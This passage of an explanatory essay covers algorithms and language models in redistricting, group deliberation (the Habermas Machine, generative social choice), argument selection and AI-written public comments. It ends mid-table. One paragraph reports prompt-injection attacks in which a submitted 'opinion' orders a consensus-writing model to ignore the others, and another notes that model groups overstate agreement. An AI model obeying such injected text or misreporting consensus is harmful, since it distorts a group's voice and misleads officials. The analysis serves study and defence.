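Both tests reject the map that gives 39 per cent of voters a quarter of the seats and accept the one that gives them none. The arithmetic is correct and anyone can repeat it, but the hypothetical tied vote almost never occurs in Utah. Opponents of the bill pointed out that the political scientists who developed the partisan bias test had warned against using it in uncompetitive states.

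The ensemble could have corrected this because it starts from Utah's real geography. But before making the comparison, a draft of the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 1011* discarded every simulated plan that failed the partisan bias test. That would remove maps like the one on the left from the baseline, much as a declared partisan aim does under *Callais*.

In November 2025 Judge Dianna Gibson found that the legislature's map was an "extreme" partisan gerrymander that broke Proposition 4. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that she chose another map, with one district around Salt Lake City that favours Democrats by more than 17 points and three that Republicans dominate. It was by far the best for Democrats of the three maps before her. The legislature argued that the challengers had drawn their maps to help Democrats, which may also be true, but that doesn't make the partisan bias test sound.

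People can thus manipulate redistricting through their choice of metric, without lying about a vote or miscalculating a number. This is easiest when the same people pick the metric and the map on the same day. Adopting the metric before anyone draws a map would help, though Utah's politics are predictable enough for lawmakers to know years ahead which party a metric would favor. Using several metrics and asking why they disagree gives more protection. An expert interviewed in *This is the Most Brazen GOP Gerrymander Yet*, published by the advocacy site Democracy Docket, compared this to a doctor ordering a range of tests before making a diagnosis.

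### Should an algorithm draw the map?

To stop legislators from drawing districts in their own interest, a state could publish criteria and have a program draw the districts. Anyone could rerun the program, and nobody could alter it to favour an incumbent without changing the published code. Mislove, Fauci and Mattei (2025), three professors at Tulane University, told the Supreme Court in the Louisiana case that algorithms can balance several criteria at once. They argued that an algorithm could produce a plan that fully remedied any violation of the Voting Rights Act without giving race undue weight.

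Critics reply that every neutral-looking criterion favours someone. Compactness, for example, has several standard measures, and litigants in Ohio used three of them. Polsby–Popper is 4π times a district's area divided by the square of its perimeter. Reock divides the area by that of the smallest circle around the district. The convex hull ratio divides it by the area that a rubber band stretched around the district would enclose. The districts of the nine-square state come in two shapes:

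| District shape | Polsby–Popper | Reock | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.59 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| L | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.86 |

A program that maximises the convex hull ratio picks plan A or B, either of which gives the corner Greens two seats. A program that maximises the Reock score picks one of the other eight, which gives them one seat. All ten plans have the same Polsby–Popper score. A legislature that knew where the Greens lived could get the result it wanted by choosing the formula.

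How much the choice of criteria matters varies by state. Herschlag and colleagues found that protecting Ohio's towns more strictly hardly changed the parties' results. In Missouri, McWhorter and colleagues found that keeping self-described communities together spread Democratic and minority voters more evenly across districts. No criterion is neutral by definition, as critics say, but some choices make little practical difference, and a state can use an ensemble to identify them before it commits to its criteria.

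People can also manipulate a map-drawing program through the information they give it. Many states try to keep *communities of interest* together and ask residents to describe them. In California, the Democratic Party organised supporters to testify for maps that would help it, and in Florida, Republican consultants wrote scripts for supposedly independent citizens. McWhorter and colleagues propose limiting the influence of each testimony with a technique from data privacy. Their program draws a map at random, favouring maps that respect the testimonies. Adding or removing one testimony can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about e^ε, which for ε = 0.1 is an increase of at most about 11 per cent. Twenty coordinated testimonies could multiply it by e², or 7.4, although an experiment with 808 real testimonies from Missouri suggested that attacks may achieve less than this worst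 case. A smaller ε gives more protection but reduces the influence of honest residents.

A random draw can also pick a map that shuts out a party, and that map would stay in use for a decade. In the nine-square state with the Greens in the top row, a fair lottery over the ten plans leaves them with no seat one time in ten. Colorado's legislative redistricting commission gave the algorithm a smaller role. While it was still drawing, it hired mathematicians to compare its drafts with an ensemble, so the commissioners could see when a draft was an outlier and either change it or explain publicly why they had kept it. The commission later used the mathematicians' analysis to defend its maps before the state's supreme court.

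## A language model that writes a group's common statement

The systems described so far start from options that somebody has listed or defined in advance, such as candidates, projects or lawful maps. A group that wants to state its common view on immigration or the voting age has no such list, because any text could be the answer. Referendums avoid this problem by offering two options. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Social Choice* that the British referendum of 2016 offered only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, so nobody could vote for anything in between, however popular it might have been. A language model can write the missing options, but a text cannot be checked by a recount as a vote can, so the group needs another way to know that the statement expresses its view.

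### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind named their system after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a round of discussion that takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
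2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group, for example 32.
3. A second language model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The members see only drafts that do well in this simulated election, and then rank those themselves.
5. Each member privately criticises the winning statement. The machine writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank again.
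6. The members say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, and the strength of each chain is that of its narrowest victory. Near-identical drafts do not split the vote under this rule, which matters because a language model can easily produce several versions of the same text.

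The aim is to find "common ground". *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by Tessler and others, defines this as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. The group's members never talk to each other, so they avoid the pressure to please the others but also miss the trust that can grow when people meet.

### What the experiments found

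The study had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write statements for the other five. The team trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups still chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members also endorsed them more strongly after the team corrected for length. The mediators were amateurs, and this comparison left out the round of criticism, so it does not show that the machine outperforms a professional mediator.

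In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People may prefer a text just because they worked on it, so the team ran a control experiment with 245 others. All of them wrote criticisms, but the machine received these for only some of the revised statements. The groups ranked those statements higher, so the criticisms improved the text.

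The discussions also left groups less divided. The gap between the percentage of members in the majority and the percentage in the minority grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority widens this gap by 40 points, so the effect is roughly one person changing sides in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Another 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions, and their groups did not move closer together. But opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the procedure may matter more than who writes the text.

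Finally, the Sortition Foundation recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that a real citizens' assembly would hear. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them:

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
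| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is much stronger for the first two than for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change at all.

These figures come from the team that built the machine. Critics in 2025 and 2026 have mostly accepted them and disputed what they mean.

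### A set of statements instead of one

When a group is deeply split, a single statement may have to leave out what its members care about most. Fish and colleagues therefore produce a slate of *k* statements, which may contradict each other and each of which speaks for an equal share of the participants. Their process puts two kinds of question to a language model:

- A *discriminative query* asks how highly participant *i* would rate statement α. The correct answer is the person's true rating, *u*ᵢ(α).
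- A *generative query* asks for the statement with the highest possible *r*-th highest rating in a group. If *r* is the size of the group, this is the statement that best satisfies its least satisfied member. If *r* is 1, it may suit one person perfectly and nobody else.

Suppose five statements must represent 100 people. The process calls for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, matches it to the 20 people who would rate it highest, and sets those people aside. It repeats this with the remaining 80, and so on.

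Fish and colleagues proved that if the model answers every query correctly, the result satisfies an axiom called *balanced justified representation*, a relative of the proportionality axiom for city budgets. The axiom requires a way to match each of the *n* participants to one statement, with about *n*/*k* people per statement, such that there is no group S, statement α and rating θ for which

|S| ≥ *n*/*k*, and *u*ᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every *i* in S,

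while every member of S rates their own matched statement below θ. Here α can be any text at all, including one that nobody has written. To see why the process achieves this, take any group that is large enough and agrees on some α, and consider the first of its members whom the process set aside. Until then the whole group was still available, so the process could have chosen α. It must have chosen something that the people it matched rate at least as highly as θ, and one of them belongs to the group.

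A model cannot read the opinions of a whole country at once. Fish and colleagues showed that a random sample of participants is enough if opinions are not too complex. The required sample does not depend on the size of the population. It grows with *k*⁴(*d* + log(*k*/δ)), where *k* is the number of statements, *d* measures the complexity of opinions, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For five statements, *k*⁴ is already 625.

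The team tested the process on abortion policy with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The program wrote five statements from the answers of 100 US residents, and another 100 residents rated them. The team then assigned these raters to the statements in equal groups. Of the 100, 84 had said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented, which is an impressive result on a divisive subject.

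### How a biased prediction breaks the guarantee

Suppose five cyclists and five shopkeepers discuss the future of a high street, and a program has to represent them with two statements. They would rate three possible statements on Fish and colleagues' scale from 0 to 6. The program predicts the cyclists' ratings perfectly but misjudges the shopkeepers, perhaps because they write less about their reasons:

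| Statement | Cyclists, true and predicted | Shopkeepers, true | Shopkeepers, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the street open for deliveries | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The street should work for everyone | 3 | 3 | 5 |

With correct predictions, the program would choose the first two statements, and everyone would get a statement they rate 6. These predictions lead it to choose the first for the cyclists and the third for the shopkeepers. The shopkeepers are half the group and would all rate the second statement 6, but they get one they rate 3, which violates the axiom. An auditor who saw only the predictions would find nothing wrong, because the shopkeepers' predicted ratings are 5 for the third statement and 4 for the second.

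A sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), works out how much such errors weaken the guarantee. If no prediction is off by more than β points, and the drafting step misjudges ratings by at most δ points, a group can end up with a statement up to 2β + δ points worse than one its members could have agreed on. No process that relies on equally inaccurate answers can guarantee a smaller loss. In the example, β is 2 and δ is 0, so the limit is four points, and the shopkeepers lose three. If β were 3, the limit would be six points, which is the full range of a scale from 0 to 6, so the guarantee would be meaningless. The model may also fail to find the statements with the most support. If it finds statements with only 80 per cent of the best possible support, a group has to be 25 per cent larger to be sure of representation.

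The theorem depends on the largest error, but experiments usually report the average. Fish and colleagues found an average error of 0.93 points over 500 predictions. The average error in the example is only 0.67 points over 30 predictions, because all the errors fall on one group. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models probably predict better, but a lower average would not rule out large errors for one group. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Organisers could test for this by asking a sample from each group to rate some statements and comparing the prediction errors across groups.

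The Habermas Machine is less exposed to this risk, since group members rank the final drafts themselves. But they never see the drafts that lost the simulated election, so they cannot choose them. According to the same follow-up, that election contributed more than any other part of the system to how highly people rated its statements.

### Does the statement flatten disagreement?

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine's statements left out minority opinions. They used a program that turns texts into points in space. For each question, they drew a line between the points for typical disagreement and typical agreement, and calculated how far along it each group statement lay from the majority's opinions towards the minority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and the first statements lay 29 per cent of the way towards the minority's opinions. The statements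 revised after the criticisms lay 36 per cent of the way.

This is good evidence that the machine does not simply side with the majority, but it reflects only how far a text leans towards agreement. A statement such as "some of us have doubts" may score as a compromise without giving any reason for those doubts. Outside readers saw no difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority's view.

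In a group of five, the minority is one or two people, and the model can easily take in everything they write. Minority views are harder to represent in larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave models 1,000 opinions at a time to summarise, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. The follow-up to the Habermas Machine acknowledges that seeking a large group's endorsement might produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further steps. People could inspect the statements at every level. But if 100 of the 1,000 share an unusual view and sit one to a table, each table's statement may leave that view out, and a view held by a tenth of the participants would then be lost in the first step.

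Some critics reject the goal. Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, as *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that high rankings show only that people like a statement, whereas deliberation should be judged by its effect on what they understand. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that members may endorse it as a fair record of where they still differ. This reply answers Volpe better than it answers the second objection, because people who rank a text highly may have understood the other side's reasons or may just have found nothing to dislike, and the experiments do not show which.

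### Predictions in place of people

Fish and colleagues also tested whether their program could tell which of two ratings was higher. It got 86.7 per cent of pairs right, and 83.3 per cent when both ratings were of the same statement, so it was not just recognising popular statements. The program is accurate enough to narrow down a long list of drafts, but much less suitable for replacing a vote, because people who lost would have good reason to ask whether it had misjudged their views.

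*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and lets AI representatives deliberate for people, who would otherwise have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. Such representatives may agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of models showed more agreement than the human discussions they were replaying. The size of the error could differ in politics, since a political question may not have a right answer as a reasoning task does. But a false report of agreement does more harm in politics, because it could persuade officials that nobody objects.

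Boehmer and colleagues had a related difficulty when they tested a newer version of their program on drug reviews and on comments from a public discussion in Bowling Green, Kentucky. They could not ask the original writers what they thought of the results, so they had GPT-4o estimate this using a second set of instructions. By this estimate, between 5 and 19 per cent of the alternative statements they tried exposed a violation of the axiom, compared with 13 to 65 per cent when GPT-4o wrote a proportional summary in one go. The structured process clearly helped, but GPT-4o's estimates of what the same people wanted agreed only weakly between the two sets of instructions, so a model's estimate of satisfaction is a poor substitute for asking people.

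One remedy is to show people the evidence behind a prediction. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a system that links each prediction to interview passages that participants can inspect. The system is meant to help the losing side accept the result. Letting members correct predictions about themselves would also help, but it would let them lie.

### Members who write for the machine

The Habermas Machine converts predictions into rankings partly to limit exaggeration. If it added up ratings instead, a member who claimed to find a draft unbearable would count for more than one who mildly disliked it, whereas in a ranking both would put it last. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to elections among drafts as well as candidates, so some members will still be able to gain by misrepresenting their views. The round of criticism may give them another reason to do so, since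 it moved statements towards the people who had been in the minority. Tessler and colleagues say that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith.

A cruder method is to submit an instruction to the model as if it were an opinion, such as an order to ignore the other opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested this kind of attack, called *prompt injection*, on models that write consensus statements. When opinion was finely balanced, attacks in favour of a proposal turned 79.2 per cent of ambiguous statements into supportive ones. They also reversed 58 per cent of the statements that had expressed disagreement.

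The simulated election should offer some protection against a hijacked draft. The draft still has to beat the others, first in the rankings that the second model predicts from the other members' opinions, and then in the members' own rankings. A system that uses one model to write a single consensus statement lacks this protection.

### Drafts that change people's minds

Group members using the Habermas Machine learn about each other only through its text, so its choice of words could influence them all. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups in the 200-person assembly that received more statements leaning towards a proposal also moved further towards it. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the model did not cause the shifts.

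This conclusion is too strong. The estimated effect was positive, and the sample was too small to exclude a modest influence. The test also looked only for differences between groups, so it could not detect a slant that appeared equally in every group's statements and moved all the groups together. On five questions, opinion did move in the same direction across groups, which could equally be a sign of such a slant or of good arguments. A better experiment would give the same opinions to several drafting models with deliberately different slants and measure whether the members' final views differed depending on the model.

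Other research gives reason to take the risk seriously. In early trials that Summerfield and colleagues review, messages written by GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's, raised Americans' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2 to 4 per cent. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents had to agree on descriptions of an ambiguous picture. A few agents helped the group converge on human-like descriptions, but when agents made up a large part of the group, it converged on theirs. Describing a picture is very different from debating asylum policy, but in the Habermas Machine a language model writes all of the shared text.

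### Choosing among people's own words

Polis is an online platform that governments in Taiwan, Australia and elsewhere have used for national policymaking. Participants submit short statements and vote on those of others. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that represent the different groups or win support across them. It does not draft statements of its own, so the result contains only statements that people wrote and voted on.

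But software still chooses which statements each person sees. Grossi describes the votes as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty because nobody can vote on thousands of statements, so the platform has to select which ones to show each person next. A statement that few people see cannot gather much support. Grossi lists this selection among the problems that do not yet have a precise definition, let alone an algorithm.

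Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, argue that in a binding vote a published rule should make this choice. Their design is for a poll in which people submit arguments for and against a proposal, and each voter sees a few from each side before voting. Voters endorse arguments, and anyone can declare that one argument supports or rebuts another. If E(*j*) is the number of endorsements of argument *j*, its score is

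E(*j*) + α · (endorsements of the arguments that *j* supports) + β · (endorsements of the arguments that *j* rebuts).

Each voter can set α and β. In Syed and colleagues' example, a city asks its residents about extending the night-bus network, and both numbers are 0.5:

| Argument in favour | Endorsements | Link to another argument | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers are stranded after 23:00 | 46 | none | 46 |
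| Night buses reduce drink-driving | 31 | rebuts "depot noise" (9) | 35.5 |
| The city already has the vehicles | 12 | rebuts "schools need the money" (39) | 31.5 |
| Shift workers are mostly on low incomes | 4 | supports the first argument (46) | 27 |
| Fewer cars at night means lower emissions | 3 | none | 3 |

A voter with room for two arguments sees the first two. Anyone can check this selection, because the rule uses only public numbers. It does not use an argument's author or text, so no program judges what the argument means or how good it is. If a voter disputes the selection, either an endorsement count or a link is wrong, or the voter disagrees with the weights. If a program had learned the ranking from data, the voter could not establish any of this.

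### The simulated attacks

Because everyone can read the rule, anyone can exploit it. Suppose someone submits a worthless argument that nobody endorses, and declares that it supports the first three arguments above and rebuts the one about schools. Its score would be half the sum of 46, 31, 12 and 39, or 64, which would put it at the top. Two such submissions would fill the voter's list.

Syed and colleagues therefore propose multiplying each link by the share of voters on the linked argument's side who have declared that link. If the 96 endorsements in favour and 78 against each came from a different voter, one person's links would add only 0.5 × 89/96 + 0.5 × 39/78, or about 0.7 points. Links declared honestly also lose most of their value, but the original five arguments stay in the same order.

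They tested the design in about 17,000 simulated polls. Their main measure was coverage, the share of all the reasons given so far that appeared in a voter's list. In one attack, a quarter of the voters worked together to flood the poll with arguments that all gave the same reason. Coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34 when every link counted fully, and to 0.44 with the correction. When the attackers backed each other's links to get around the correction, they did less damage because they had fewer different arguments to promote.

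The correction helps, but a list that covers 44 per cent of the reasons is still a poor basis for a vote. On this measure, the rule did no better than choosing arguments at random when everyone submitted real reasons, and it did worse under flooding. It did better than random choice when many submissions gave no reason, and it placed different reasons earlier in the list. It also showed voters arguments with 3.3 times as many endorsements, as expected of a rule that ranks by endorsements. The simulated voters had verified identities and never changed their minds, so the results provide little evidence about Sybil attacks or how real people would respond.

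### What auditable selection gives up

Syed and colleagues object that nobody can reconstruct how the Habermas Machine reached its statement. They argue that this makes it as unsuitable for a binding decision as an accurate vote count that nobody can audit. They do not dispute that it can find more common ground than a human mediator. They compare the need for a traceable process to the secret ballot, which people defend because a fair election needs it, whether or not it measures opinion more accurately. Germany's constitutional court reasoned similarly about voting computers.

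They report that their restriction lowers coverage by about 0.03, compared with a method that reads the reasons and picks arguments to cover as many as possible. But this comparison includes only methods that select from arguments people have already submitted, and the main attraction of a language model is that it can write something new, such as a compromise that neither side had thought of. A rule that doesn't use the text of the arguments also can't detect when two of them make the same point in different words, and it gives a new argument with no endorsements or links a score of zero, however good the argument is.

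The case for auditable selection is therefore strong when the result binds people, and much weaker when a group only wants help with a first draft that it can reject. The two approaches can also be combined. Syed and colleagues would let language models help label arguments at the time of writing, when the author can see and correct the labels, as long as no model decides what voters see. Similarly, an organiser could publish all of a model's drafts alongside the members' own and let real votes decide between them under a published rule.

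A group of five could read every draft, so it would not need predictions. In a group of 1,000 with 32 drafts, each member could read four drawn at random. Each draft would have 125 readers, enough to estimate its support to within about nine percentage points. This estimate would be less precise than a full vote, but it would not depend on how well a model understands shopkeepers, and anyone could check the arithmetic. Random sampling would not stop a slanted set of drafts from influencing their readers.

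## Public consultations written and read by machines

In a *public consultation*, officials publish a proposal, such as a new rule for gas heaters, and invite anyone to comment before they decide. A national consultation may receive 100,000 comments, far more than the few dozen drafts that a group of 1,000 people can divide among themselves to read. US federal agencies must consider the comments, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) notes, and a court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. English courts require officials to consider responses conscientiously. In both countries, officials may still reject what most respondents wanted if they have good reasons.

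A comment can influence officials by giving them information or by adding to the numbers on one side. If someone points out that a planned bus route passes under a bridge too low for the buses, it doesn't matter whether a driver or a machine wrote the comment, because officials can measure the bridge. The number of comments on each side is informative only if they come from different people who hold the views expressed.

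### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. These barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. More than 22 million comments arrived. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, later investigated and found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021):

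| Source | Fake comments | Position on net neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the industry group Broadband for America | over 8.5 million | against |
| A 19-year-old in California | over 7.7 million | for |
| Unknown | over 1.6 million | for |

The 19-year-old, a college student, used automated software and made-up identities, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Broadband for America spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The money went to lead generators, firms that were supposed to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards but faked their consent instead. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes an advertising company that claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people. It had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records stolen in a data breach and posted online.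 Most of the others came from a list it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier.

The investigators traced the names to these sources and obtained internal documents in which the campaign stated its aim of giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. They found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. More than three years after the repeal, three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. The chairman had proposed the repeal himself, so the fake comments may have helped to justify the decision without changing it.

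### California's gas heaters

Language models, which played no part in 2017, now let a campaign word every letter differently, so officials can no longer spot a mass mailing by looking for identical sentences.

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality agency voted 7–5 against rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, compared with a handful for most items. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick and publicly took credit for the result.

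The agency's staff found some clear signs of forgery. Several messages in different people's names came from one CiviClick address, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them.

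Nobody has established how many of the 20,000 were forged. Even if the five were a random sample, three out of five would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign and says the company approached over half a million people. If so, only 4 per cent of them had to agree, which is plausible.

The effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, and the rules would have passed if two members had switched sides. But almost 40 local governments opposed the rules too, and a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action. Twenty-two state and local officials asked for an investigation in March 2026, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental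 group that had supported the rules.

A campaign may not need thousands of emails. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) describes a similar dispute around San Francisco. A software company that uses AI sent regulators at least 85 emails for the Bay Area Council, a business group. Ten of the supposed senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had sent nothing. The regulators' staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the campaign, but it isn't clear what the money paid for.

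### One person, once

In a *Sybil attack*, someone gains influence by posing as many different people. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty in preventing such attacks as balancing authenticity against privacy and free speech.

The simplest defence is an official digital identity. Estonians can sign petitions to their parliament with a state-issued card or phone, and EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Respondents have to trust the state not to invent citizens or keep a list of its critics. Someone on disability benefit may hesitate to criticise the department that pays it while logged in under their own name. The method also excludes the roughly 800 million people worldwide who have no identity documents.

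*Proof of personhood* aims to show that each account belongs to a different person without identifying that person. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises and checks that no earlier user had the same pattern. More than ten million people have signed up. Users must trust the scanner's makers, and the system excludes anyone who has no scanner nearby or objects to the scan. Data protection authorities in several countries, including Spain and Kenya, have ordered the project to stop collecting scans.

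A version without biometrics is the "pseudonym party". Everyone who wants a token comes to a public place at the same hour, the organisers close the doors, and each person receives one token on the way out. Nobody can collect two tokens, because that would mean being in two places at once. But organisers in every town would have to be honest, and people who are ill or at work would miss out. So far only small experimental projects have tried this.

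*Anonymous credentials* separate the identity check from the comment. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks a person's identity once and signs a secret number *s* on the person's phone without seeing it. Each consultation has its own public number *h*. When the person comments, the phone attaches the tag

*t* = *h*ˢ (modulo a large prime)

and a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer signed the *s* behind it. A second comment from the same person carries the same tag, so the website can reject it.

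For example, let the prime be 23 and Maya's secret be 7. In a consultation on heaters with *h* = 2, her tag is the remainder of 2⁷, which is 13. In one on buses with *h* = 3, her tag is the remainder of 3⁷, which is 2. With realistic numbers, nobody could tell that the two tags belong to one person unless they knew how the two values of *h* are related. Here 3 is the remainder of 2⁸, so anyone who knows the exponent 8 can raise 13 to that power, take the remainder to get 2, and link Maya's comments. As with the trapdoor in the Swiss voting software, the remedy is to derive each *h* from a public text.

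The issuer can't tell who wrote which comment, but a dishonest issuer could sign secrets for people who don't exist, and anonymity would hide the fraud. Publishing the number of credentials issued in each district would expose only large frauds. The issuer also needs a way to cancel the old secret when someone loses a phone, or that person could comment twice. Anonymous credentials exclude the same people as official identity does, plus anyone without a suitable device. World uses tags of this kind, and Google's digital wallet can prove a user's age with zero-knowledge proofs. Governments do not appear to have used anonymous credentials for a large consultation yet.

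Any of these methods would have blocked the student's invented identities in 2017 and made the stolen names useless. They would not stop a campaign from paying real people to lend their credentials. Officials should keep accepting comments from companies, foreigners and people without credentials, who may know something important. A sensible rule would be to read every comment for its content but count only verified people.

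### Why detecting AI text does not help much

Some US agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). But honest people also use AI to write, especially if they struggle with official language or are writing in a second language. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 comments are forgeries written by AI, and that AI helped write 40 per cent of the 9,000 genuine ones. A perfect detector of AI writing would flag 4,600 comments, of which 3,600, or 78 per cent, would be genuine. It would not have caught the forgeries of 2017, when forgers needed only stock sentences and lists of names.

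The problem in these cases is the use of people's names without permission, and an agency can ask those people directly whether they agreed. The Californian staff asked after the comments were in, so they couldn't tell whether the 167 people who didn't reply had agreed. If a website requires each sender to confirm by email before it accepts a comment, it can reject those that nobody confirms. This would stop forgers who have only a list of names, but not those who can create thousands of mailboxes.

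### How Consult sorts responses

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year. Its Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside government, built a tool called Consult to help officials read the answers. By 2026 it had supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, and the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing, according to Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping*. Consult works in four steps:

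1. A program goes through all the answers to a question and groups those on similar subjects, which produces a list of themes such as "cost" or "safety".
2. Officials who know the subject merge, split, add or rename themes.
3. A language model reads each response and assigns it one or more themes.
4. A dashboard shows how often each theme occurs and lets officials open the original responses.

To measure accuracy, the team asked reviewers to correct the assigned themes and compared the results using the F1 score. If Consult and the reviewer agree on TP themes for a response, Consult adds FP that the reviewer rejects, and it misses FN that the reviewer adds, then

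F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose a reviewer finds "cost" and "safety" in a response and Consult finds only "cost". The score is 2/(2 + 0 + 1), or 0.67. The team averages the scores over all responses.

The first live test of Consult was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports an average score of 0.76, with no corrections to 60 per cent of responses. In a larger test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that Consult's agreement with one reviewer averaged 0.816, while agreement between two reviewers was 0.710. The scores were almost the same for respondents with and without disabilities.

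The two figures do not show that Consult agrees with people better than people agree with each other. The reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, and half of them moved on within 19 seconds, so anyone who accepted what was on the screen raised the score. The figures also come from different phases of the test, and scores can differ greatly between phases. On responses from an organised campaign, Consult scored between 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers in the first phase, while the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, it scored 0.86 against one reviewer.

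The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives a better idea of how seeing a tool's answers affects the results. It reports that a similar tool had an F1 score of 0.93 when reviewers corrected its work, but 0.75 when analysts had coded the responses without seeing its answers. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the answers may not explain the whole gap. A score of 0.75 is still respectable, because sorting opinions takes judgement. On the questions where the department could make the comparison, people generally agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the tool.

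### Where Consult went wrong

Consult tended to leave themes out. In the benefits test, reviewers added a theme 19,047 times and removed one 6,498 times. Consult was particularly bad at identifying responses that didn't fit the list of themes. In the Scottish test, it used the label "Other" 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times, though the reviewers sometimes did so by mistake or only to mark a negative tone. They later found most of the missing themes on Consult's original long list, so those themes had been lost when the list was shortened.

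Makinson and colleagues argue that small errors matter little because policy depends mainly on which themes are most common. On one Scottish question, they report that Consult and the reviewers had the same top three themes but ranked the first two in opposite order. Consult counted 318 responses for its top theme and 277 for its second, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329 for the same two themes.

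Relying on the ranking also rewards anyone who floods a consultation. On the same question, the reviewers found the least common theme in ten responses and the third most common in 142. A campaign could have moved the least common theme into third place with 140 fake responses, each worded differently by a language model. A more accurate tool would still count the fakes. The Incubator for AI analysed the campaign responses on disability benefits separately from the rest, which is a good precaution when officials know that a campaign exists.

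### The gas main under the footbridge

An average can also hide the loss of a rare but decisive point. Suppose a town receives 1,000 responses about a new footbridge, and three of them mention a gas main under the planned foundations. Two programs sort the responses:

| | Program X | Program Y |
|---|---|---|
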